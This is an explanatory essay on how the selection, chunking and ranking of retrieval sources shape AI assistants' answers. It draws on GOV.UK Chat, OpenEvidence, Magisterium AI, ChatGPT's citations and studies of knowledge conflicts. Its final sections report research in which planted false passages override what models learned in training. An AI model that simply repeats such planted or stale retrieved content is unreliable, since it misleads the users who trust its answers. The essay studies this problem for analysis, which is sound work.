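# How the choice of retrieval sources shapes what AI assistants say

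## What is a grounding corpus, and how does it shape an answer?

A grounding corpus is the set of documents that an AI assistant may look up to answer a question. It might be a library of medical journals, a government's web pages, the teaching of one church, or whatever a web search returns. The organisation that deploys the assistant, called its operator, curates the corpus, which means choosing which documents to include, how to label and rank them, and when to remove them.

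Most such assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search component finds relevant passages and a language model then writes an answer from them. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term and used Wikipedia as its corpus. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Hagen, Mothe and colleagues), the report of a 2025 research seminar, describes how a written text with references replaces a search engine's list of links. Searchers compared the sources in such a list and chose among them, whereas a RAG system makes most of that choice before the answer appears.

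### One question, followed through the system

GOV.UK Chat is a chatbot that answers from the UK government's website. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which built it, has documented it unusually well, in *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) and elsewhere, so it is a useful example. The official transparency record, *GOV.UK Chat* (2025), published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), includes the sample question "How do I apply for a UTR?" A UTR is the number the tax office uses to identify a taxpayer.

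The first step, selecting pages for the index, happens long before anyone types the question. GOV.UK has over 700,000 pages, and about 100,000 of them reach the index. A filter removes whole documents whose metadata (labels such as the document's type) suggests they are likely to contain personal data, along with content that the team considers unsuitable for a chatbot. The developers' documentation, *govuk-chat*, lists more conditions. A page must be in English and in a format that the software supports, and it is excluded if it has been withdrawn. A page with the wrong metadata is left out even if it names no one, and no later step can bring it back.

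Software then splits each page into passages, because search works better on short pieces than on long documents. The 100,000 pages become roughly 700,000 passages. GOV.UK Chat splits pages at the headings. Lewis and colleagues split Wikipedia into 21 million blocks of 100 words. OpenAI's developer guide, *Retrieval*, gives a default of 800 tokens (words or parts of words), with 400 tokens of overlap between neighbouring passages. Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) surveyed the field in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing* and concluded that there is no general rule for passage size.

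Splitting a document into passages often separates the text from its date and author, which usually appear at the top. Anthropic's *Introducing Contextual Retrieval* (2024) gives an example from a company filing: "The company's revenue grew by 3% over the previous quarter." On its own, the sentence identifies neither the company nor the quarter. Footnotes get separated from the main text in the same way. If a committee makes a recommendation on page 3 of its report and one member dissents in a note on page 40, the two end up in separate passages, and a search may find the recommendation without the dissent.

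Engineers can fix some of this. GDS attaches the page's description and the headings above it to each passage. *Improving Contextual Retrieval for Long Documents using Semantic Chunking and Hybrid Retrieval* (2026) recommends timestamp and authorship labels to keep obsolete text from spreading. Anthropic had a model write 50 to 100 tokens of context for every passage, and the share of relevant documents missing from the top 20 results fell from 5.7% to 3.7%.

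Next, an embedding model converts each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings lie close together. It does the same to the question when it arrives. The retriever, the component that scores passages against the question, then compares the two vectors *q* and *d*, often by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{sim}(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\|q\|\,\|d\|}$$

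OpenAI gives example scores for sentences matched against the question "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence dating the first lunar landing to July 1969 scores 65%, though it shares no words with the question. A sentence naming Neil Armstrong as the first man on the moon scores 43%, and one about eating a moon cake scores 28%.

Converting a passage into an embedding loses some of its meaning. Exact strings can be lost, so a search for the error code TS-999, to use Anthropic's example, may return pages on error codes in general. An abbreviation like UTR may be missed in the same way, and many systems add an older kind of keyword search to catch such terms. Embeddings also poorly capture stance, meaning whether a passage is for or against something. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (Sparacino, Toni and Dejl, 2026) tested three embedding models by instructing them to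 find arguments on one side of a claim. Before any special training, about 40% of what the best performer returned on one test set took the opposite side.

The retriever ranks the passages by score. GDS then adjusts the order with weights for different document types, which its data scientists worked out with content designers to move current and relevant material up. Similarity scores also have unintended biases. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tested retrievers on pairs of documents that differed in a single respect. Retrievers gave higher scores to short documents, facts near the beginning, repeated names and literal matches with the question. When a decoy combined these features but lacked the answer, even good retrievers preferred the document with the answer less than 10% of the time. The researchers built the decoys to mislead, so this figure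 doesn't estimate how often retrievers fail in everyday use. But the same biases are likely to count against a dissenting footnote, which comes late in its document and may never repeat its subject's name.

The model then receives only the *k* highest-ranked passages, called the top-k, so a passage ranked just below the cutoff has no effect on the answer even though it is in the corpus. OpenAI's service returns 10 passages by default and 50 at most. Anthropic tried 5, 10 and 20 and got the best results with 20.

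Last, the language model writes an answer from the question, the remaining passages and the operator's instructions. In GOV.UK Chat, the instructions are to base answers only on GOV.UK guidance. The model condenses several passages into a few sentences, so conditions and exceptions can be lost at this stage too. The answer links to its source pages, so the user can check what the model used, but not what was left out at earlier stages.

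Newer "agentic" systems loosen this sequence by letting the model control whether to search, what to search for and when to stop (Tang, Li and colleagues, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, 2026). This gives the model a chance to recover from a bad first search, but it can still search only the sources the operator has connected.

### Retrieval and training

Documents also influence answers through training. A developer trains a model on a vast body of text by adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers inside it. After that the parameters stay fixed, and the model cannot point to the passage that supports a right answer. Documents for retrieval remain outside the model as readable text, so an operator can add or delete them without changing the model. Lewis and colleagues called the parameters parametric memory and the document index non-parametric memory, and showed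 that replacing the index updates what the system can answer.

Deleting a document from the corpus does not remove what the model learned from it or from similar texts during training. GDS instructs its model to ignore its training data, but that instruction does not remove what the model learned either. On one set of questions, Lewis and colleagues found that their system answered correctly in 11.8% of the cases where no retrieved passage contained the answer. Current models are much larger than theirs and have learned far more. Researchers have to measure how tightly a corpus controls an answer.

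### Four kinds of corpus

GOV.UK Chat uses a closed, curated collection, meaning documents enter only if they meet the operator's conditions. Responsibility is easiest to assign with this kind of corpus.

A licensed feed divides responsibility between the operator, which picks the publisher and pays for access, and the publisher, which still decides what to publish. *Invisible Source Skew* (Klonick and DiResta, 2026) gives the example of Reddit, a discussion site that has data licences with OpenAI and Google, each reportedly worth $60 to $70 million. Such a licence can cover training, retrieval or both, and outsiders may not know which.

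An assistant that searches the open web has the largest and least deliberately chosen corpus. Nobody approves the individual pages. Search rankings, lists of blocked sites, paywalls and publishers' rules against automated copying determine which pages it can use, for commercial and technical reasons as often as editorial ones.

The fourth kind consists of files that the user supplies, but the platform's defaults still shape the result. Ten passages of 800 tokens make 8,000 tokens, or about 20 pages by Anthropic's rule of thumb, so a question about a 300-page contract retrieves at most a fifteenth of it. For collections under about 500 pages, Anthropic advised skipping retrieval and giving the model everything. File formats also matter. OpenAI's *Assistants File Search*, the manual for an earlier version of the service, lists images inside documents among the known limitations, so a number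 that appeared only in a picture of a chart was missing from the corpus even though the user had uploaded the file.

Products often combine these sources. An assistant may search a company's own files first and then the web, and the user may not notice the switch.

### A faithful answer can be false

An answer is faithful when its claims match those in the retrieved passages, and correct when its claims are true. Anyone with the passages can check faithfulness by comparing texts, but checking correctness requires knowledge of the world.

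Klonick and DiResta reported in August 2026 that Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that the company xAI generates with AI, had apparently not updated a single article since April 24. In its articles, SpaceX had not yet gone public and the actor Vincent Pastore was still alive. Suppose someone asks an assistant whether SpaceX is on the stock market. The retriever returns the Grokipedia article, and the model writes that the company has not yet gone public. The answer matches the passage and cites it correctly, but it is false. If the model had ignored the passage and answered from more recent training, the answer would have been correct, but a strict test of faithfulness would have marked it down for not matching the passage.

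GDS judges both the groundedness and the factual accuracy of GOV.UK Chat's answers against GOV.UK content. Groundedness requires an answer to follow the retrieved content, while factual accuracy requires its facts to agree with GOV.UK sources. These criteria catch different errors, since an answer can follow the wrong page faithfully and contradict the right one. But if the relevant GOV.UK page contains a mistake, an answer that repeats it meets both criteria.

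### What removing two passages does

Suppose that ten passages in a corpus bear on a disputed question. Seven support view A and three support view B, and the system draws three at random for the model. There are 120 ways to draw three passages from ten, and 35 of them contain only A passages. The chance that at least one B passage reaches the model is

$$1-\frac{35}{120}\approx 71\%$$

Now the operator removes two of the B passages, perhaps because a licence has run out. Eight passages remain, with 56 possible draws, and 35 of those still contain only A passages:

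$$1-\frac{35}{56}\approx 38\%$$

An auditor who looks through the corpus will still find view B, but in most draws the model writes its answer without a passage that expresses it.

Adding passages can have a similar effect to deleting them. If seven more A passages are added to the original ten, the chance falls to 1 − 364/680, about 46%. A larger *k* raises the chance. With five draws from the reduced corpus of eight, it climbs back to 5/8, about 63%.

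Real retrievers rank by similarity, so the calculation shows only the direction of the effect. The same question in the same words will normally retrieve the same three passages, so the chance for that question is either 0 or 100%. Removing two B passages has no effect if they ranked eighth and ninth, but if one of them was the only B passage in the top three, removing it can leave the assistant with none. If scores track topic and mostly miss stance, as Sparacino and colleagues found, then the ranking of A and B passages on the same topic depends on other features, such as length and wording, which have little to do with the merits of either view.

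### Implicit value choices

An implicit value choice is a selection that favours some facts, framings or interests over others without anyone presenting it as a judgment. For example, an engineer might remove the two B passages because the software could not read their file format. This would have the same effect on the answer as an editor's conscious judgment to remove them because they supported B.

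GOV.UK Chat's language rule is a real example. *govuk-chat* lists the requirement that a page be in English among the technical preconditions, next to the one about supported formats. This rule excludes the pages that the UK government publishes in Welsh. Many of them are translations, so few facts may be lost, and there may be good practical reasons for the rule. But it still favours some readers over others, and a note for programmers is an odd place to make that decision.

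The filter for personal data is a more mixed case. DSIT states its purpose openly, so the decision to put privacy first is explicit. The effect on coverage is less clear, because the transparency record's entry on the completeness and representativeness of the data is "N/A". Government Digital Service wrote in 2026 that answers rely on "all of the published guidance on GOV.UK", whereas the index in October 2025 held about one page in seven. These statements can both be true, because GOV.UK also carries press releases, statistics and other material, but that means somebody has decided what counts as guidance. *About GOV.UK Chat* tells users that the tool only uses GOV.UK guidance, and they would have to go to the developers' documentation to find out how guidance is defined.

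Klonick and DiResta use "invisible source skew" to describe the combined effect of many routine decisions like these, each sensible on its own. Their term also covers training data. Every selection favours something, so every corpus involves an implicit value choice, and saying so is not an accusation. Including everything doesn't avoid this, since an unfiltered corpus favours whichever side publishes most.

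## Who chooses the sources, and for what reasons?

Some documents enter a corpus because an editor or engineer judged them reliable. Others enter because the operator could afford a licence or because nobody held the copyright, and many stay out because a paywall or technical block stopped the operator's software. Even operators who deliberately restrict their sources choose them partly for reliability and partly for availability. One such operator serves doctors, another serves users of UK government services, and a third serves Catholics.

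### Medical journals under licence

OpenEvidence answers doctors' clinical questions from medical literature and lists its references. Advertising pays for the assistant, so verified health professionals in the United States and Canada can use it free. Martyniuk and McNeil (2026) trace how its sources grew in *OpenEvidence*, a review for health librarians. Daniel Nadler, the company's chief executive, has said that it began with material it could use freely under copyright law, such as publications of the US Food and Drug Administration and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The company obtained licences later.

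OpenEvidence (2025) announced a multi-year agreement with the publisher of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It covers everything the journal and four related titles have published since 1990. The JAMA Network, another group of medical journals, signed a few months later. Wiley followed in March 2026 with a licence that includes Cochrane's systematic reviews, which pool the evidence on a medical question. Wiley, which Cochrane calls its publishing partner, signed the contract that brought those reviews to OpenEvidence. In August 2026 Springer Nature agreed to let physicians retrieve and cite its content, according to *Springer Nature and OpenEvidence announce agreement to maximise exposure of trusted findings* (2026).

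The journals' editors pick the individual articles, as with any licensed feed. Wiley told R&D World that its feed would update within a day of publication, so OpenEvidence has little time to assess an article first.

OpenEvidence applies its own judgment when it ranks sources. Its announcement *Why Was This Source Cited?* explains three labels that appear next to references. "Highly Relevant" means that the company's proprietary algorithm rates the source as directly useful for the question. "Top Journal" means that the source appeared in a highly regarded journal, such as *The Lancet* or NEJM, and "New Research" means that it is less than a year old. The announcement doesn't list the top journals or explain how much prestige or novelty counts in the ranking. The labels also apply only to sources cited in the answer, so a doctor can't use them to find out which sources ranked too low to be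 cited.

The librarians Martyniuk and McNeil compared OpenEvidence with UpToDate, an older reference work that names its authors, on one question about cervical screening for women aged 18 to 30. OpenEvidence gave 13 references, 12 of them American and 7 from the past two years. UpToDate gave 74, 50 of them American and 16 from the past two years. When they repeated the question a month later, OpenEvidence gave 23 references, 19 of them American. One question can't establish a pattern, but they also found that OpenEvidence's default answers are often written as if the practitioner were American, and that Canadians have to say they are not American to get more suitable results.

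A larger test suggests that telling the tool where you work may not be enough to get local sources. In *Promise or Precaution*, Benjamin, Masters and colleagues (2026) had eleven clinicians in six countries put ten standard cases to OpenEvidence, with each clinician naming their hospital and country. The clinicians rated 88% of the answers as completely or almost entirely accurate, but most references came from the United States and none from the Global South. A Canadian search about acute coronary syndrome returned no reference to the Canadian Cardiovascular Society's guidelines, and the answers to searches from Kenya about a child with fever did not mention malaria.

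The researchers rated the answers themselves, and only three of the eleven worked in the United States. They did the searches in mid-2025, before the Wiley and Springer Nature agreements. They could not tell at which stage the local material dropped out. The Canadian guidelines may have been missing from the corpus. Material on malaria was almost certainly there, since the CDC and NEJM have both published on it for decades, so that failure more likely happened in the ranking or the writing, which more licences would not fix. Benjamin and colleagues suggest weighting retrieval by how common a disease is locally, as well as by how much literature exists on it.

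Outsiders have no full list of OpenEvidence's sources to check this against. Librarians at Quinnipiac University say they do not know exactly what the company's training data contains or when it adds new data. Nadler has confirmed that the company trained its model on the full text of NEJM, but Martyniuk and McNeil could not establish whether it also trained on the content covered by its other licences. When the company had deals only with JAMA and NEJM, AusDoc's *JAMA and NEJM back $1.5 billion AI ‘that cannot hallucinate’* reported an expert's concern that relying on just two journal groups raises new questions about bias. OpenEvidence has since added more publishers, but the large ones among them are all American or European.

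### Government pages, filtered by type

Government departments decide what to publish on GOV.UK, and GDS decides which of those pages GOV.UK Chat may use. The chatbot needs a filter for personal data because departments sometimes have to publish such data for legal reasons and GDS does not want the chatbot to repeat it, as DSIT explains in the chatbot's privacy notice.

In the same notice, DSIT writes that the chatbot "needs most of the data GOV.UK has" to give the most accurate answer, but the chatbot has about a seventh of the site's pages. That fraction may mislead, because a few kinds of routine notice could make up most of the excluded pages. A breakdown of those pages by type would show whether this is so. Government Digital Service gives none in its transparency record, though it mentions a detailed paper on how the filter works and how well it performs.

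A configuration file determines which document types GOV.UK's chat search uses. According to *Which GOV.UK Content is used in Chat Search?*, developers can run a command that prints the types as a simple list, for "stakeholders who struggle with schemas". This suggests that people other than programmers look at the selection.

GDS can also remove single pages. *Excluding content from the index* tells developers to add the page's identification number to a file in a private code repository and then run a command that deletes the page's passages. The only example is a page with personal information, where secrecy makes sense because a public list of such pages would help people find them. But the same procedure works on any page for any reason, and nobody outside GDS could tell which reason applied.

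Other omissions result from where the government keeps its information. DSIT says the chatbot cannot search ons.gov.uk, the Office for National Statistics website, or services such as the one for claiming Universal Credit, a welfare benefit. Someone who asks about unemployment figures might reasonably expect a government chatbot to have official statistics.

These choices affect many more people than they did a year ago. The Government Digital Service capped its 2025 chatbot test at 2,000 users for four weeks. In May 2026, it announced that it was opening the chatbot to everyone who uses the GOV.UK app.

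### A library of Church documents

Magisterium AI answers questions about Catholic teaching. "Magisterium" means both the Church's authority to teach and what it has taught. Longbeard, a private company founded by Matthew Harvey Sanders, launched the assistant in July 2023.

The criterion for inclusion has loosened since then. In 2023, Religion News Service's *Artificial intelligence program poised to shake up Catholic education, doctrine* described a collection containing only official church documents. By April 2024 the collection held more than 5,700 magisterial documents and over 2,300 works of theology and philosophy, according to *Catholic chat bot*, an article on the US bishops' conference website. *Magisterium AI in Theological Inquiry and Religious Education* (Ang, 2025) puts the total a year later at 26,323. Ang teaches at a pontifical university in Rome and had access to some of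 Longbeard's confidential material.

Even people close to Magisterium AI describe its contents differently. Hallow, an app that offers Magisterium AI to its customers, tells them that the documents, including saints' writings, fall within the Church's magisterium. Ang classes saints' writings as scholarly works outside the magisterium. A user who trusts Hallow's description could mistake one saint's opinion for official teaching.

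Longbeard lets users suggest documents, and it has worked with pontifical universities to digitise their libraries. More than 11% of the feedback that Ang examined was about the database, the largest share for any topic. One user wanted only formal teaching, without the interviews that popes give on aeroplanes or statements from bodies such as the International Federation of Catholic Medical Associations. Ang disagreed, arguing that what a pope teaches matters more than where he says it, so an interview can carry authority. Ang also argued that official teaching leaves many questions open, such as what "fire" symbolises in Matthew 3:11, so a corpus of official documents would be of little help with them. Over 6% of the feedback made a similar point. Ang also sees deciding who is competent to make these choices as a challenge.

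Users have little control over which sources an assistant uses. Ang asked the assistant about blessings and told it to disregard *Fiducia Supplicans*, a Vatican declaration on the subject, but it still cited the declaration.

The mixture of official and unofficial documents has already caused a dispute. An opinion column, Religion News Service's *The dangers of letting AI represent Catholic teaching*, accused the assistant of presenting a contested view of women deacons as settled fact and citing two articles from a conservative academic journal as support. Sanders has also replied to criticism of the name, which he chose to describe the scope of the library. "The AI is not the Magisterium," he says in a response quoted in Catholic Stand's *"Magisterium" is a Library and a Catholic ChatGPT*, which compares the product to a law library rather than a judge.

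Magisterium AI is only partly like a law library. A visitor to a law library takes down the books and can see that one is a statute and another is a professor's commentary, whereas Magisterium AI selects the passages and writes the conclusion, which is closer to the work of a law clerk. Users can browse its source library on the website, but they can't see which sources Longbeard considered and rejected.

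### Selection by price, access and copyright

Even when an assistant searches the open web, with no equivalent of Longbeard's staff or GDS's configuration file, publishers restrict its sources by putting articles behind paywalls. The operator's crawler, a program that fetches web pages, may then get only a headline and a summary. For a medical study, that usually means the abstract, which gives the main result but often leaves out the conditions under which it holds. Benjamin and colleagues raise this problem even for OpenEvidence, which they say relies on freely available abstracts for part of its evidence.

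Publishers can also block crawlers. An assistant that can't read a newspaper's investigation may still find a blog post about it, and will then pass on the blogger's account. An operator can get access by paying for a licence. None of this depends on the quality of the article. A publisher with careful editors has more to protect, and so more reason to charge or block, than a site that wants as many readers as possible.

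Copyright has a similar effect. The legal scholar Amanda Levendowski argued in 2018 that it steers AI developers towards text that is old or free, because other text carries legal risk. OpenEvidence's early sources fit that description. Works of the US federal government have no copyright in the United States, so a company avoiding legal trouble could start with American health agencies and add other sources later. Copyright may be one cause of OpenEvidence's American slant, although the location of its customers and of the leading journals would also favour American sources.

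Older religious texts can be easier for developers to use because their copyright has expired. A developer could copy the Baltimore Catechism, a nineteenth-century American summary of Catholic doctrine, without permission. The 1997 *Catechism of the Catholic Church* is still under copyright. Ang wants AI systems to give the newer book precedence, but a developer without a budget for licences has a reason to use the older one.

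### Invisible source skew

Klonick and DiResta identify three ways that invisible source skew, the combined effect of routine decisions, can arise. A company can change how its assistant retrieves sources, so that a site the assistant relied on nearly disappears from its answers. Assistants can keep citing a site that is no longer maintained, as with Grokipedia. And a company can acquire unusual data for training.

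Their example of unusual training data comes from Spirit Airlines, an American carrier that went bankrupt. On August 14, 2026, Spirit named Google the winner of an auction for its internal records, with a $10 million bid. The records include about 100 million emails and 500 million messages from the workplace program Teams. Google has promised to remove personal information, and the sale was not yet final when Klonick and DiResta wrote. They point out that a healthy company would not sell its internal email, so a model may learn how businesses work largely from businesses that failed. They acknowledge that nobody outside Google knows how it would use the data or how much weight the data would have.

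The word "skew" implies that there is a correct mix of sources, which Klonick and DiResta don't define. They argue more convincingly that the selection is hard to see. They write that newspapers and libraries were never neutral in what they selected, but a reader could see the source and work out which institution had chosen it. Both are harder to identify in an AI answer, and no one has to announce changes to the selection.

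### Reddit's disappearance from ChatGPT's citations

Reddit has twice lost most of its share of ChatGPT's citations. OpenAI did not publicly explain either drop. All the figures come from outside analytics firms cited by Klonick and DiResta. These firms can count only the citations in the answers they collect.

In September 2025 Reddit's share fell from roughly 10% to around 2%, and its stock lost more than 10% of its value. Analysts attributed this to an obscure change at Google, which had stopped supporting a setting called "num=100" around September 11. The setting had let automated tools fetch 100 search results at once. Without it, companies that collect search data could see only the top 10 or 20.

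For this to explain the drop, ChatGPT must have depended on Google's results, directly or through a supplier, and many of the Reddit pages it cited must have ranked below the first 20. Both could be true, and the dates roughly match. But the analytics firm Semrush thought the change was probably too small to explain the whole decline, and suggested that OpenAI may also have deliberately rebalanced the sources ChatGPT cited most. Google would have changed ChatGPT's sources by accident, whereas OpenAI would have done so on purpose and without disclosing it.

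The second drop came in August 2026, and another firm, Promptwatch, recorded it daily. From July 18 to August 7, Reddit averaged 3.83% of the citations in ChatGPT's search answers, among the largest shares of any site. On August 8, ChatGPT changed how it splits a user's question into several search queries, and Reddit's share began to fall the same day. It dropped below 1% on August 14 and averaged 0.52% over the next few days, a decline of 86%. The timing suggests that the change caused the decline, but outsiders have no other evidence that it did.

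A source's share of citations can fall even if an assistant cites it as often as before, because the assistant may cite other sources more. That can't be the main explanation here, since ChatGPT's total citations would have had to grow more than sevenfold within days to bring Reddit's share down from 3.83% to 0.52%. The two drops are hard to compare. Reddit's share was about 2% after the first and nearly 4% before the second, which could mean that it had partly recovered or that the firms count differently.

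Reddit had licensed its data to OpenAI, so a licence evidently does not guarantee that an assistant will keep citing the licensed material. The retrieval system determines how much the assistant uses the material it has permission to use.

It is unknown whether the answers got worse. Reddit has first-hand accounts that exist nowhere else, but also a lot of confident bad advice. A doctor might welcome the change in answers about drug doses, while someone who wants to know what chemotherapy feels like might lose the most useful source.

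### Which sources ChatGPT cites on health

In *Authority Signals in AI Cited Health Sources* (2026), Jacques, Datuowei and colleagues asked ChatGPT 5.2 Pro 100 questions chosen at random from a collection of common health searches. They asked them all on a single day in January 2026, requested sources and links each time, and collected 615 usable citations.

| Type of source | Share of citations |
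|---|---|
| Medical institutions | 30.6% |
| Government | 19.3% |
| Commercial health sites | 12.4% |
| Websites of professional practices | 11.9% |
| Encyclopedias | 10.7% |
| Professional associations | 8.6% |
| Peer-reviewed journals | 5.7% |
| News media | 0.8% |

The researchers report that 75.7% of ChatGPT's citations went to established institutions. They count Wikipedia as one, though some readers would not, and the figure is 65% without it. Either way, ChatGPT mostly cited organisations a doctor would recognise.

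The cited sources belonged to 248 organisations, but ten of them received 52.8% of all citations. Wikipedia and two American hospital groups, the Mayo Clinic and the Cleveland Clinic, together received 30%. If one of those hospital groups took an unusual position on a treatment, many users would see it presented as the standard view.

Pages from well-known sources can also be hard for readers to check. Only 13.3% of the pages from medical institutions listed any references, whereas every encyclopedia page did. Across all sources, 64.7% of pages named no author, and 40.7% either dated from before 2020 or had no visible date.

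Jacques and colleagues measured which sites ChatGPT cited but did not establish why. ChatGPT may favour hospitals because OpenAI tuned it to, or because hospitals rank high in web searches. The cited sites had a median score of 89 out of 100 on a commercial measure of website prominence, which fits both explanations. To distinguish between them, researchers would have to compare the pages ChatGPT cited with those its search returned but it did not cite.

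### Does a vetted corpus give better answers?

Operators who restrict their sources can be accused of choosing what people read, but they have a strong reply in that someone has to make that choice. They cannot lawfully use everything, and a model that receives ten or twenty passages for each answer leaves out nearly the whole corpus every time. A closed collection also gives an assistant a reason to stop when its sources don't cover a question. GDS holds that where guidance is limited, a partial answer or none is better than a misleading one.

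They also claim that vetted sources produce better answers. OpenEvidence calls this "gold in, gold out", according to Knowledgespeak's coverage of the Wiley deal. The evidence is mixed. Benjamin and colleagues cite two evaluations from 2026 that compared OpenEvidence with leading general-purpose models. Vishwanath and colleagues found that the general models did better at every stage, while Feng and colleagues found that OpenEvidence's answers were more accurate, more useful to clinicians and better sourced. Both teams used American questions, but they chose and matched their expert raters differently.

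Neither comparison isolates the effect of the corpus, because OpenEvidence and its rivals also differ in their models, ranking and instructions. A cleaner experiment would give one model the same questions twice, once with the vetted collection and once with the open web.

One question in Ang's tests of Magisterium AI was about medieval popes who had allowed abbots to ordain priests, although church law reserves ordination to bishops. ChatGPT answered that such ordinations would be invalid, which the Church has never declared. Magisterium AI gave a better answer, explaining that the exceptions met the needs of monasteries. But it cited only the Code of Canon Law, and Ang found no source for the explanation. The Washington Post's *A Catholic AI app promises answers for the faithful. Can it succeed?* (2025) described 27,000 church-related documents as the assistant's only sources. The explanation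 may have come from one of them without a citation, or from what the underlying model had learned in training, in which case the vetted corpus doesn't account for it.

The open web did better on another question. Ang asked why the Holy Spirit had to come after Jesus's Ascension, and Magisterium AI produced seven paragraphs that Ang found conventional and vague, with citations to papal and liturgical texts. A simple Google search led to two paragraphs on the Catholic Answers website that explained the point using a passage from the Letter to the Hebrews. Magisterium AI presumably had that passage too, since Hallow lists Scripture among its sources, but it seems to have lacked a document that connected the passage to the question.

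## How closely does the answer follow the corpus?

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compares how 15 models judged the same claims with and without a vetted corpus. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had already rated the claims. It supplied both the documents in the corpus and the standard for a right answer, so the results also bear on how much power a curator has over the answers.

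### Fact-checks with the verdict attached

PolitiFact uses a six-point scale: true, mostly true, half true, mostly false, false, and "pants on fire" for false claims that are also ridiculous. DeVerna and colleagues took 6,137 claims from its archive for 2007 to 2024. They gave each model a claim and the name of whoever made it, and had it choose one of the six ratings or "not enough information".

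The models came from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. Each first judged the claims without any material from the researchers, though some could search the web. Each then judged them again with a curated database of 24,451 PolitiFact articles, summarised by GPT-3.5. For each claim, a retriever gave the model the three, six or nine most similar summaries.

They scored the results with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1. For any one rating, precision (*P*) is the share of the model's uses of it that match PolitiFact's, and recall (*R*) is the share of PolitiFact's uses that the model reproduces. F1 combines the two, and macro F1 averages the six results with equal weight, so a model can't score well by getting only the common ratings right:

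$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R},\qquad \text{macro }F_1=\frac{1}{6}\sum_{i=1}^{6}F_{1,i}$$

| Model | Alone | With web search | With six summaries | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | n/a | 0.38 | n/a |

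On their own, the standard models scored roughly 0.1 to 0.3. Reasoning modes made little difference. Where they helped, they added 0.06 on average, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 0.03 lower than the standard Gemini 2.0 Flash. Search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 and GPT-4o mini's by about 0.35, but both Gemini models did slightly worse with it. DeVerna and colleagues think this is partly because the Gemini models almost never cited a web page. The database raised every model's score, by 233% on average, and most scored close to 0.9 with it.

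These scores are impressive, but each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict on the claim, and a model succeeded by matching that verdict. The right summary was among the first three for 96% of claims, so a model could usually find the verdict and copy it. The scores therefore measure deference to PolitiFact as well as accuracy. If PolitiFact had got a claim wrong, a model that repeated the mistake would have gained a point.

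DeVerna and colleagues conclude that the models are limited by access to the right information, not by how they reason about it. That may be true, but the models would have scored much the same by simply copying the verdicts they were given. The researchers could have tested for copying by deleting the verdicts and leaving the evidence, or by planting some wrong verdicts to see whether the models repeated them.

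Without help, a model may score low even when it knows the facts, because the line between "half true" and "mostly false" is a matter of judgment and the model may draw it differently from PolitiFact. DeVerna and colleagues cite 2023 work by Hoes and colleagues in which GPT-3 matched PolitiFact on nearly 70% of claims when it only had to choose between true and false. So the database probably helped partly by supplying PolitiFact's way of drawing the line. Web search may have helped partly for the same reason, since GPT-4o linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim in 46% of its answers. The newest of these models date from early 2025, and current ones might need less help.

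Even when given the verdict, the models did not always repeat it. GPT-4o with both search and summaries, the best performer, gave "pants on fire" to only 64% of the claims PolitiFact had rated that way. It probably rated most of the others "false", which it used too often. Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, never scored above 0.44, so a model apparently needs some skill to follow its sources.

The models also often gave a rating when the right summary was missing, even though they were instructed to answer "not enough information" if the summaries were irrelevant. Retrieval seldom failed, so this result rests on few claims. Still, it weakens the argument that a closed collection gives an assistant a reason to stop, because the assistant also has to notice when it should.

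DeVerna and colleagues then looked at which sites the GPT search models cited. They took reliability scores from NewsGuard, a company whose journalists rate news sites, and estimated each site's political leaning from whether Democrats or Republicans shared it more on Twitter. The models tended to cite highly rated sites that leaned left, even after the researchers excluded PolitiFact. They write that the model or its search system may favour the left, or that accuracy and political leaning may be correlated among the available sources. Because they measured leaning by who shared a site, a site can also count as left-leaning even if its articles favour neither party.

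### When a passage contradicts what the model learned

Researchers who study knowledge conflicts use planted wrong answers as a standard method. In a knowledge conflict, a passage contradicts what the model learned in training, or two passages contradict each other. Longpre and colleagues established the method in 2021 by replacing the answer in a passage with another name. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) gives the example of a passage that names London as the capital of France. In the 2021 study, the models often gave the answer they had memorised instead of the one in the passage.

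The crude substitution was probably part of the reason, because a passage with one name swapped may no longer make sense. In 2024 Xie and colleagues used fluent passages that supported the false answer, and models followed them 96% of the time, according to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026). *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) reports that Wu, Wu and Zou, also in 2024, found models more likely to follow a passage when their own knowledge was weak.

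More recent results suggest that a single passage usually overrides what a model learned in training. In the tests in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, four of five models followed the passage in 94% to 100% of cases, and the level of certainty made little difference. Even an irrelevant passage can have this effect. A model that can correctly name the director of *The Dark Knight* may get it wrong after being given an unrelated passage about medieval poetry. Cheng and colleagues found in 2024 that models disregarded what they had learned in over 60% of such cases. Retrieving the wrong pages can therefore make an assistant less accurate than retrieving nothing.

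Models are less likely to follow a source when they have already given an answer. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as what percentage of Americans thought of God as a judge in 1973. They then told the model that a named news site had given a figure, which was either correct or wrong by a factor of two or three, and asked it to answer again. Across nearly 670,000 trials, newer and larger models were generally better at keeping a correct answer. When the site's figure was wrong, GPT-5 kept its correct answer 92% of the time, compared with 58% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

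GPT-5's result may not carry over to an assistant with a grounding corpus. A RAG system normally gives the model passages before it answers, which is closer to the tests where models almost always followed the passage. Asking the model for its own answer first might make it more sceptical of the passages, but many operators want it to follow them. GDS, for example, tells GOV.UK Chat to ignore its training data.

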